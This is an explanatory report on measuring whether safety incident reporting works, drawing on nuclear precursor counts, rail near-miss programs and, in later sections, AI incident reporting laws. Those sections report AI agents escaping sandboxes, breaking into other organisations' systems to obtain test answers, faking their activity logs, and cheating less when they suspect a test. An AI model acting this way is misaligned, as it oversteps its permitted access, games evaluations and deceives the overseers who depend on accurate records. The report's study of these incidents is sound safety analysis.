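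Bayesian analysis adds information from outside the study. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing which accident rates were plausible before the study, and updates it with the new data. A gamma prior works like extra data, as in Hauer's correction for a bad year. Suppose records from similar railroads count as two accidents in four years. After three more years with no accidents, the estimated rate is 2/7, or 0.29 accidents a year, and the upper 95 percent limit is 0.68 instead of the rule's 1.0.

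Analysts who use a "noninformative" prior still have to choose one, because there are several and they can give different estimates. After three years without a serious accident, one common choice gives an average rate of 0.33 accidents per year and another gives 0.17. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts and argues that analysts should be "candid" about what they know rather than conservative.

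Combining a site's few accidents with a prior estimate is a good way to estimate a risk, but when the aim is to judge a program, it can hide how little the study found. Suppose the analyst's prior is that the program probably multiplies the accident rate by 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale, and the site has three accidents before the program and one after. The combined estimate is 0.76. The site's data get only 6 percent of the weight, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the prior. Using this prior also means assuming that the site resembles those the prior was based on. If those sites volunteered and had keen managers, the estimate will reflect that advantage.

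### Counting precursors in nuclear power

No US power reactor has suffered core damage since Three Mile Island in 1979. Roughly 100 reactors have run for most of that time, for a total of about 4,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, this record rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one accident in 1,500 reactor-years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore counts precursors to core damage. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program began in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), and mainly assesses the risk from all plants together rather than from each one. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the process:

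1. Federal rules require plants to report certain events. Idaho National Laboratory screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and drops about 85 percent of them.
2. An NRC analyst reviews the rest and rules out more with simple calculations.
3. For those that remain, the analyst takes a computer model of that particular plant, which contains the combinations of failures that could damage its core, and changes it to match the event. Equipment that failed in reality fails in the model, and other equipment keeps its usual chance of failing.
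4. A second analyst and a manager check the result. If it is a precursor, the plant has 30 days to comment.

The result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given what had already gone wrong. Here is a much simplified, invented plant that has just lost its outside electricity supply. Its core will suffer damage only if both emergency generators fail (a 2 percent chance each), a steam-driven pump fails (5 percent) and operators do not restore power in time (10 percent). If the failures are independent, the probability is

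0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 2 × 10⁻⁶

If one generator was already broken that day, the first 0.02 becomes 1 and the probability rises to 10⁻⁴. Real models also include causes that could disable both generators at once.

When equipment is broken but the plant never needs it, the analyst calculates how much the probability of core damage rose during that time. If the invented plant spent half a year with one generator out and had a 2 percent chance of losing outside power in that time, the increase is 0.02 × (10⁻⁴ − 2 × 10⁻⁶), or about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

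The NRC counts a case of broken equipment as a precursor if the probability is at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), an important precursor at 10⁻⁴ and a significant precursor at 10⁻³. The latest significant precursor on its list is from 2002, when the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had leaking nozzles and a damaged reactor vessel head, among other problems. The NRC put the probability at 6 × 10⁻³, or about one in 170.

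For events such as a reactor shutdown or a loss of power, the lowest threshold is higher than one in a million at some plants. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts a loss of outside power at South Texas with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶. But it leaves out a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana with a higher probability, 6 × 10⁻⁶, because Waterford's threshold was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

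The same report counts 10 precursors in 2024 and 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. Only two of the 74 were important precursors. The NRC found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence", which implies there were no significant precursors that year.

The NRC tests for trends by fitting a Poisson regression with one unbroken trend line, according to its *ASP Trend Analysis Guidance*. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a trend. For all precursors over the decade, the p-value was 0.6. The NRC tested nine overlapping groups and found one trend, a decrease at boiling-water reactors with a p-value of exactly 0.05. With so many tests, that result could easily be chance.

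The lack of significant increases is not enough to show that the plants' risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective, as the NRC infers. If the amount of reactor operation was the same each year, the standard error of the yearly trend is about 4 percent. A rise of 5 percent a year would leave the precursor rate 55 percent higher in the last year than in the first, but this test would detect it less than a quarter of the time. Even a flat rate would not show that oversight was responsible, because nobody knows what the rate would have been without it.

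Counting precursors equally also ignores how dangerous each one was. The NRC has an index that adds up their risk instead, but the two important precursors make up about 65 percent of the decade's total, so small numbers are still a problem.

### When do fewer precursors mean fewer accidents?

Precursors can stand in for accidents only if the two are linked in the right way:

expected accidents = number of precursors × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

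A minor event is a precursor to a serious accident only if the two share a causal path. Otherwise, the probability that one leads to the other is zero. In 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant stuck open, which led operators to mistakenly cut off emergency cooling water. The same sequence damaged the core at Three Mile Island eighteen months later, so the Davis-Besse event was a precursor. A worker slipping on the stairs at a nuclear plant is not a precursor to core damage, however often it happens.

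The second factor, the chance that a case leads to a collision, must also stay the same. If a reporting program halves the number of trains that pass a stop signal, but mostly by preventing harmless cases where a train stops a few metres late, the remaining cases are more dangerous on average. If the chance of a collision per case rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 600, expected collisions fall by 17 percent rather than 50.

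Medicine has a formal version of this problem. Trials often measure a surrogate, such as blood pressure, because the outcome that matters, such as death, takes years. In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- Once we know the surrogate, knowing whether the patient had the treatment tells us nothing more about the true outcome.

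The last criterion is the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment's whole effect to act through the surrogate. Soon afterwards, a surrogate failed in a famous case. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, and two drugs suppressed them very well, but the drugs more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo.

For a reporting program, the last criterion requires that two yards with the same precursors have the same accident risk, even if only one has the program. The criterion is not met if the program also teaches crews to recover from mistakes, in which case precursors understate the program's benefit. Precursors overstate the benefit if immunity makes crews careless in ways the chosen precursor doesn't capture, which also violates the criterion.

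Checking a surrogate against Prentice's criteria requires accident data, but surrogates are needed precisely because those data are scarce. Researchers usually address this by establishing the link between the surrogate and accidents across a whole industry over many years, then relying on it at individual sites. Even then, a surrogate that works for one kind of program may not work for another.

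### The dispute over Heinrich's ratio

Many safety managers believe that minor and serious events occur in a fixed ratio. The idea goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance official, who wrote in 1931 that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If that ratio always held, reducing minor events of any kind would reduce deaths in proportion.

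Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele point out that nobody can check the figures, because Heinrich's records have not survived. They also argue that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, is a common example. BP had treated its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe, but the number of falls and cuts is a poor measure of the risk of an explosion.

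Heinrich's defenders can reply that the ratio referred to accidents of the same kind, which is a much more reasonable claim. RAIB (2026), Britain's rail accident investigator, makes a similar assumption when it warns that a string of near misses involving track workers "will ultimately lead to an accident". It cites the death of a worker struck by a train in Hertfordshire in March 2026. A train narrowly missing a worker and a train hitting one have most of the same causes.

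The number of near misses per accident can differ greatly between kinds of event. For example, a rail yard might have 280 slips and 20 run-through switches a year, where only the run-through switches can lead to a derailment. A program that halves only the slips reduces total near misses from 300 to 160, or by 47 percent, but does not change the risk of a derailment. An evaluator should therefore pick a specific precursor for a specific accident, because a total that mixes many kinds of event will mostly follow the most common kind.

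### How traffic engineers tested a surrogate

Road engineers have done more than most to check their precursors against accidents. In the late 1960s, researchers at General Motors began counting traffic conflicts, situations in which two road users would have collided if neither had braked or swerved. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before the two would hit each other if they kept the same speed and direction. A car 15 metres behind a stopped van and travelling at 10 metres a second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Observers, or software analysing video, can count every case in which the time to collision falls below a fixed limit.

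In the 1980s, William Glauz and colleagues compared conflicts with accident records at 46 junctions around Kansas City. Some types of conflict predicted a junction's average accident rate nearly as accurately as its own accident history did. But busy junctions have more conflicts and more accidents because they have more traffic, so a measure could predict accident rates well across junctions and still be useless for telling whether a new sign at one junction made it safer.

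A more relevant test is whether conflicts and accidents change together when engineers change the road. Emanuele Sacchi, Tarek Sayed and Paul deLeur published such a test in 2013, on redesigned right-turn lanes in Penticton, British Columbia. Collisions and conflicts fell by similar percentages. That is close to what an evaluator of a reporting program would want to know, but the study covered only a few junctions and one kind of improvement. Another kind, such as a campaign that made drivers brake earlier, might reduce conflicts by much more than collisions.

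Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko estimated in 2006 that three to six weeks of observing how narrowly vehicles missed each other could be about as informative as four years of collision counts. Their method extrapolates from the narrowest misses to collisions, so it assumes that collisions follow the same pattern as near misses and do not have separate causes, such as drivers who never look.

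### Why near-miss reports can't be the outcome

A reporting program produces its own long list of precursors, but that list fails Prentice's last criterion as a measure of the program's effect because the program changes the capture probability. Collecting more data does not fix this. There were no C3RS reports before C3RS began, however many close calls there were. Traffic conflict counts would have the same problem if drivers reported their own conflicts and a new road sign asked them to do so.

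Many locomotives carry recorders that log speed and braking whether or not there is a reporting program, so an evaluator could count emergency braking instead of reports. Reports are still useful for deciding which accident precursors to count, since they show the problems crews encounter.

### Sandbox tests of AI models

Serious incidents involving AI models are also rare relative to how much people use them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. After finding the fourth, Anthropic scanned about 481 million Claude transcripts and found no others as severe. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts. At that rate, detecting that a safety measure had halved the risk would take about 5.4 billion transcripts from before the measure and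 another 5.4 billion from after it.

It is also unclear which measure of exposure to use. Three of the four incidents came from an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500. The incidents were not independent either. All four happened in tests that one outside partner had built and that a configuration error had connected to the internet, so statistically they are closer to one event than to four.

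A developer can avoid waiting for accidents by creating the dangerous situation on purpose. In November 2026, Anthropic reported results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

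With rates this high, small samples are enough to detect large differences. About 20 scenarios per model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap between 39 and 3.1 percent. Telling 3.3 from 3.1 percent would take about 120,000 scenarios per model, so the results don't show which of the two best models has the lower rate.

The test rate resembles the NRC's conditional probability, because it assumes that one layer of protection has already failed. The risk in real use is a product:

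chance of harm = chance the sandbox is weak × chance the model exploits it × chance that this causes harm

The test estimates only the middle factor. If a reporting program led a developer to fix its sandboxes, the first factor would fall but the test rate would not change. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent can't be credited to any one measure, because it compares models that may differ in many ways.

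### When a model suspects a test

A rate measured in tests is a useful precursor only if its relation to behaviour in real use stays the same from one model to the next. An AI model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, whereas a reactor valve sticks as often during an inspection as at any other time.

Suppose two models would each exploit a weak sandbox 10 percent of the time when they don't suspect a test, and never when they do. The older model suspects a test in 30 percent of test scenarios and the newer one in 70 percent, so the older model exploits the sandbox in 7 percent of test scenarios and the newer one in 3 percent. The newer model looks 57 percent safer, but the two are equally dangerous in real use if neither suspects a test there.

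Something like this may be happening. An independent test by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often models cheated on a task that tempted them to. (Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.) Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark had very different effects on two versions:

| | Without the line | With the line |
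| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model appears to cheat 87 percent less than the older one when the line is included, and 40 percent less when it is not. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative, but it shows that a comparison between models can depend on how obvious the test is.

In Anthropic's own audits, a judge found that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test, and that this shaped a real choice, in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

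Tests can understate how well a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when it was told the test's correct purpose and fell substantially when it was told an incorrect one. The bias therefore seems to depend on the purpose the model infers, which may change with every new model and test.

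To use test rates as precursors, a developer would have to measure this gap for each model, as OpenAI has started to do, and correct for it. Comparisons between models are still valid if every model does worse in tests than in real use by the same proportion, but if that proportion changes, a fall in the test rate could reflect a change in how much the models suspect they are being tested.

A model's belief that it is in a test can also cause an accident. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the systems the model broke into were real.

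## Can a safety gain be traced from a report to a fix?

When accidents are too rare to compare, an evaluator can still trace what followed a single report. Suppose a crew reports a switch that is hard to see, the railroad fits a reflector, and crews stop running through the switch. It seems fair to give the report some credit, regardless of the accident statistics.

### Finding hazards instead of counting them

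Some people think a reporting program should be judged by whether its reports can be traced to fixes, and the best-known statement of this view comes from healthcare. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, recalls that the reports that launched the patient safety movement stressed learning from critical incidents. Over the next 15 years, however, healthcare organisations mostly built online forms, categories and analytical tools. Patient Safety Learning's summary of the article condenses the complaint to "we collect too much and do too little".

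According to Macrae, learning comes from the inquiry, investigation and improvement that follow an incident. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of a program. A better measure is how many hazards the program revealed and how many of them were fixed. Patient Safety Learning's *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) summarises a related article, which argues that the volume of reports overwhelms local and national systems, and that these systems should focus on helping healthcare providers learn locally.

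A research group that had analysed more than 50,000 primary care reports from England and Wales replied to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*. The group agreed that simply collecting more reports is not a sensible aim, but it had developed a way to draw lessons from large collections of them. The two sides disagree about how much anyone can learn from reports in bulk, and neither treats the number of reports as a measure of safety.

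A single report is enough to reveal a broken switch, and nobody needs a controlled trial to justify repairing it. But a list of hazards found and fixed does not measure an effect on safety. The railroad might have found the same hazard at its next inspection, the fix might not work, and the meetings might have kept managers from something more useful. An account of how a report improved safety can also be plausible at every step and still probably be wrong. If it has five independent steps, each 80 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

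### Process tracing

Process tracing is a method, used mainly in political science, for finding out whether one thing led to another in a particular case. The investigator works out which steps must have happened if the suspected cause was responsible, then looks for evidence of each step and of rival explanations. For a reporting program, five links have to hold:

1. The organisation did not already know about the hazard.
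2. A report revealed it.
3. A fix followed because of the report.
4. The fix was capable of preventing the event.
5. The type of event it targeted became rarer after the fix, while other types did not.

If managers already knew about the hazard, they might still have acted because of the report, but the evaluator then needs evidence that they would not have acted otherwise.

If a report led to a fix, the report must be older than the order for the fix. If the railroad ordered a camera in March and the report arrived in May, the report did not cause the order. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera called this a hoop test, because an explanation that fails it is ruled out, though passing it doesn't prove much. "Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports an explanation, but the explanation can be true without it. For example, minutes in which managers cite the report when approving the camera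 would almost prove that the report led to the fix, but the absence of such minutes might mean only that nobody kept any.

Bayes' rule makes the difference precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the report led to the fix ÷ chance of it if the fix would have happened anyway)

Suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the report led to the fix. At a railroad with poor records, there might be a 40 percent chance of finding such minutes if it did and a 2 percent chance if it did not. Finding them raises the odds to 20 to 1. Failing to find them multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.98, which lowers the probability only from 50 to 38 percent. At a railroad that recorded every decision, failing to find them would nearly rule out the claim.

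Ranney and colleagues used a simple version of this reasoning. They checked that employees had sent in reports, peer review teams had analysed them and the railroads had made fixes, because they would not trust a safety effect unless the steps leading to it had happened.

### A camera in a rail yard

At Site 1, the foreman could not see one part of the yard. When the foreman threw a crossover switch, which lets trains move from one track to another, a train might still be passing and could derail. The railroad put a camera there. The evidence in Ranney and colleagues' evaluation supports some of the links better than others:

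| Link | Evidence about the camera | Documented? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hazard was not already known | None on what managers knew about the blind spot | No |
| A report revealed it | A C3RS case describes the foreman not seeing the train | Yes |
| A fix followed | The list of corrective actions includes the camera, without a date | Mostly |
| The fix could work | The camera removes the blind spot if the foreman checks the picture | By reasoning only |
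| Targeted events fell and others did not | Human-factor derailments fell across the site, but there are no figures for this switch or for other causes | No |

The first gap matters because the peer review team's case involved a derailment. Ranney and colleagues found that employees who reported minor derailments to C3RS also tended to tell the railroad. Managers may therefore have already known that trains were derailing there, and perhaps why.

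Interviewees said derailments were falling because of the camera and other fixes, including reflective targets that show crews which way a switch is set. The interviewees knew the yard well, but people who have worked on a fix tend to believe it works.

Tracing can also set an upper limit on what a fix achieved. At its old rate, Site 1 would have had about 232 human-factor derailments after corrective actions began, but it had 137, or 95 fewer. The camera can't have prevented more derailments than would have happened at that switch. If one a year would have happened there, the camera accounts for at most five of the 95. An evaluator could add up the limits for all the fixes, and if the total were only 30, most of the improvement must have come from something else. Ranney and colleagues don't give derailment counts for individual locations, so nobody can calculate this total from the published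 evaluation.

The path from report to fix is better documented at Site 2, and it bypasses most of the program. A crew that ran through a switch could report it to C3RS, which protected them from discipline, and call their supervisor, who had the switch repaired immediately. The peer review team also recommended changes to prevent run-throughs, such as better lighting, but was not sure they worked, because run-throughs continued. If C3RS reduced derailments at Site 2, it was probably mainly because crews called their supervisors. Comparing derailment rates could not have shown this. The role of these calls matters for the industry's dispute over immunity, because crews would have been less likely to make them without protection.

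Site 2's team also credited C3RS with reminder signs where the electrified track ends. The team said the signs saved $60,000 a year in repairs to pantographs, the arms on train roofs that collect current from overhead wires. This outcome is promising to trace because the damage is specific and results in a repair bill. But the evaluators recorded perceived savings with or without evidence, and nobody has published the repair bills from before and after the signs went up.

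### Did more reports bring more safety?

The first link, that the railroad did not already know about the event, seems to hold fairly often. Ranney and colleagues classified 1,630 reports from three pilot sites. In 910 of them (56 percent), the reporter had told only C3RS, and the evaluators concluded that the railroad would not otherwise have known about those events, which included speeding and near collisions.

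That percentage describes events, not hazards. A railroad may know that its paperwork on speed limits confuses people without knowing that a certain crew was speeding on Tuesday. Managers may also know about an event but learn its cause only from a report.

In medicine, one sign that a drug works is that patients who take more of it improve more. If reports themselves make railroads safer, we'd expect sites with more reports per employee to improve more. The pilot sites did not follow this pattern:

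| Site | Reports per month per 100 eligible employees | Derailments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.37, later 0.87 | Fell relative to a comparison site |
| 2 | 0.75, later 0.45 | Fell, with no comparison available |
| 3 | 0.57, later 0.80 | Fell, with no comparison available |
| 4 | 3.10 | Fell no more than in the comparison area |

Site 4 had about three times Site 1's average reporting rate but no apparent safety benefit. Ranney and colleagues attribute its vague reports to employees who cared more about immunity than about preventing the next close call. Managers disciplined some employees who reported, including one who lost six months' work, and the reports became even vaguer. The peer review team struggled to find causes, and few fixes followed.

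Site 4 therefore provides little evidence about whether fixes prevent derailments, because it made so few fixes. It does show that the number of reports is a bad measure of how much of the program a site received. The number of fixes aimed at derailments would be better, but records of corrective actions were incomplete at all four sites.

Ranney and colleagues looked partly at what the reports were about. Around a third of the cases at Sites 1 and 2 concerned derailments or switches, which fits their argument that Site 3 improved less because it got a lower dose. But Site 4 could still have had the highest dose by this measure. It had so many reports that it would match Site 1's rate of such cases per employee if only about one in nine concerned derailments or switches.

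Trying several measures of dose until one fits is as risky as trying several start dates. Four sites can be ranked in 24 orders, so even a meaningless measure has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of their safety gains.

An improvement partway along the chain also does not guarantee an improvement at the end. Employees at all four sites, including Site 4, rated their supervisors as fairer by the end of the pilot than at the start.

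### What kinds of fix did railroads make?

Multer and colleagues classified 232 corrective actions that railroads had taken in response to C3RS reports, using categories adapted from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel:

| Type of fix | Examples | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrative or organisational | Operating rules, training, supervision | 101 | 43.5% |
| Symbolic | Signs, job aids, written notices | 63 | 27.2% |
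| Engineering | Gates, sensors, physical barriers | 36 | 15.5% |
| Behavioural | Using proper tools, holding a safety briefing | 32 | 13.8% |

This bears on the fourth link, whether the fix could work. A barrier that physically prevents an accident is usually more reliable than a rule somebody has to remember, but only 36 of the 232 fixes were engineering changes. The rest mostly depend on people noticing, remembering or obeying something. Some of these can still address the cause, as a reflective target does when crews run through a switch because they can't see how it is set. But 30 of the fixes consisted of reviewing or following existing rules or procedures, which seems unlikely to help crews who already knew the rule and slipped.

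Multer and colleagues had expected most of the changes to be administrative, because those are often easier and faster to make. The railroads supplied the list voluntarily, so it may not be typical, and the categories don't show whether any of the fixes worked.

Fixes can also fade. At Site 1, crews had to change speed many times within a short distance because of track maintenance, so the railroad merged slow zones that were within ten miles of each other. Interviewees said this was hard to keep up. Speeding was the most common subject of C3RS cases across the pilot sites, but Ranney and colleagues could not find a reliable measure of it, so they could not check whether fixes reduced it.

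The designers of C3RS intended railroads to monitor their fixes, and *Developing an effective corrective action process* (Multer, Ranney and colleagues, 2013) includes monitoring as a step. The pilot sites did little monitoring. A decade later, all but one of the railroads that Multer and colleagues studied still lacked formal tracking. One peer review team relied on later reports of the same kind of event and on asking employees about the fix. Since March 2024, the teams' software has let them record whether a fix is approved, on hold or implemented, which documents the third link but not the fifth.

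The Federal Railroad Administration's July 2026 evaluation of the three freight terminals did not measure safety outcomes either, which was sensible so early in a pilot. It assessed employees' trust and awareness and how well the peer review teams worked. Its researchers talked to the teams and safety managers during the first nine months, read their records of reports and fixes, and gave them feedback every three months.

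The researchers found one fix that was limited to a single terminal. The team there identified a safety issue with outdated terminology and updated the wording. When the researchers asked, the team agreed that other locations probably had the same problem, but it had not proposed the change for them. Those locations would have made a good comparison group if anyone had counted the misunderstandings that the old wording caused.

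### What a traced chain leaves out

Tracing is most useful for ruling out claims that a program caused a particular fix or safety gain. It can show that managers ordered the fix before the report arrived, that accidents began to fall before the fix, or that the program could not have affected the type of accident that became less common.

Tracing individual fixes can't measure the size of an effect, because that requires an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The first four links could all hold even if a new track layout, introduced in the same month, caused the entire improvement. It also misses any harm the program does elsewhere, and any benefit that leaves no record, such as greater alertness among crews.

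Organisations also tend to publicise the fixes that seem to have worked. Suppose a railroad makes 40 fixes that have no effect, each for a different type of event that happens four times a year on average. By chance alone, about 17 of these types will be less common the year after the fix than the year before, and about nine will fall by at least half. If the railroad tends to act after a bad spell, regression to the mean will push both numbers higher. The railroad could present any of the nine as a convincing success.

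A fairer test is to choose fixes at random before looking at the outcomes, and to trace every one chosen. If the events each fix was meant to prevent became less common after 9 fixes out of 20, the fixes would have done about as well as useless ones, since chance alone would produce a drop about half the time.

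## How could an AI incident reporting system be evaluated?

The most reliable evaluation designs depend on choices made before a program starts, such as who joins first and which records to keep. Some AI incident reporting programs have already started.

### What exists in late 2026

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more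 than $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same size thresholds and a very similar definition but gives developers less time to report, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. In the European Union, a code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the code.

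The US federal government has no such law. In October 2026, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force began work with a 120-day time limit (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

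Two further arrangements are voluntary. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, which would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses and turn them into advice for everyone. SAFE is modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system. OpenAI has separately promised to publicly report misbehaviour by its own models.

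| Arrangement | Status | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule |
| EU code of practice | Safety chapter has applied since August 2025 | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches, 15 for serious harm |
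| White House process | Under design in October 2026 | "Immediately" |
| SAFE | Draft published on 4 August 2026 | 4 business days for a first confidential report |
| OpenAI's disclosures | Announced on 16 September 2026 | Publication in 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |

Neither California's law nor New York's requires anyone to find out whether reporting reduces incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals every year. The state's Department of Technology must review new evidence annually, but only to recommend changes to three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. New York's oversight office will publish totals from January 2028 and may suggest changes to the act. Published descriptions of SAFE and of OpenAI's procedure do not mention an evaluation. The EU's AI Act provides for periodic reviews, but these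 cover the whole law rather than focusing on whether reporting reduces incidents.

### A break-in below the reporting threshold

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safety filters switched off and the models confined to a sandbox. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its testing.

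A California official told a state hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena think the agents' behaviour arguably met parts of that definition, but it would be hard to show that it materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

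This matters because the official count is an obvious outcome for an evaluation to study. California's first annual total is due on 1 January 2027, and it could be zero for a year in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. If it is zero, later totals couldn't show a decline in such incidents. It is also unclear whether companies are complying, as the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said at the August hearing.

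The threshold may soon change. OpenAI has asked for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. These seem like good changes, but each would raise the number of reported incidents as soon as it took effect. An agency that adopts them should also keep classifying incidents under the old definition, at least for a while.

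### Why AI is harder to study than railroads

There are few frontier developers, and the Future of Life Institute's regular assessment of the leading companies covers only nine. Even if all nine joined a program in random order, one bad month at one company could dominate the result. Each state law starts on a single day for every company it covers, so companies won't join the state programs in random order. New York's law takes effect a year after California's, but the same developers fall under both, so the gap doesn't provide a comparison either.

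Models also change faster than a reporting program can mature. C3RS took six months to produce its first corrective actions at one railroad site. An AI developer may replace its main model twice in that time, and the replacement can affect safety far more than any reporting program. For example, the rate at which Anthropic's models misused a weak sandbox in tests fell about twelvefold between two versions.

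Exposure is growing very quickly. Matias and Zhang note that Meta released a system of AI agents called Muse in September 2026 and that it soon had more than four million users. If agents work four times as many hours while the risk per hour halves, the number of incidents doubles. A report under SB 53 must give the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the number of hours the company's agents worked, so nobody can calculate incident rates from the totals.

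Lessons spread more easily in AI than in railroads because thousands of companies use the same few models. Suppose a bank reports that its agent keeps trying passwords it happens to find, and the model's developer retrains the model to stop. Every other company that uses the model gets the improvement in the next update, including companies outside the program. This is good for safety, but comparing members with non-members then measures only the benefit of local fixes, such as tighter permissions at the bank.

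The agents can also corrupt the evidence. Mission Local reports that some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked parts of their own activity logs, and Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. Railroad evaluators had to worry about crews who didn't report incidents, but not about equipment that falsified its own records.

Finally, SAFE, OpenAI's disclosure procedure and the White House process all began within three months of the break-in. If the summer of 2026 was unusually bad by chance, incidents per agent-hour would fall afterwards even without any of the three, but not if more capable models had permanently raised the risk. The summer's figures alone aren't enough to tell which happened, because developers were searching much harder for incidents by the end of it.

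### What else changed in the same months

Developers and governments responded to the break-in with many measures besides reporting:

- In August, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model until it had stronger security controls, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).
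- On 29 September, the White House unveiled an executive order on advanced AI and an accord with the industry, which Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, covered.
- In October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.
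- The same month, three federal agencies published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary advice on containing agents, watching them and shutting them down.
- On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment.

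These measures would distort a before-and-after comparison in different ways. A twelve-day pause removes roughly an eighth of a quarter's training, so incidents during training should fall by about an eighth even if the risk per hour stays the same. Dividing the number of incidents by agent-hours corrects for this. Wider monitoring can prevent incidents and also reveal ones that would have gone unnoticed, and dividing by agent-hours doesn't correct for either effect.

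The effects of OpenAI's disclosure procedure can't be separated by timing from those of its monitoring and better sandboxes, because the dates are too close together. OpenAI announced the procedure four days before its September pause began. If its models misbehave half as often in 2027, any or all of the three could be responsible. Some of the monitoring may also be a result of what earlier reports revealed, in which case it is part of reporting's effect.

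### Which designs are feasible?

The prospects are better among the many companies that deploy agents than among the few that train frontier models:

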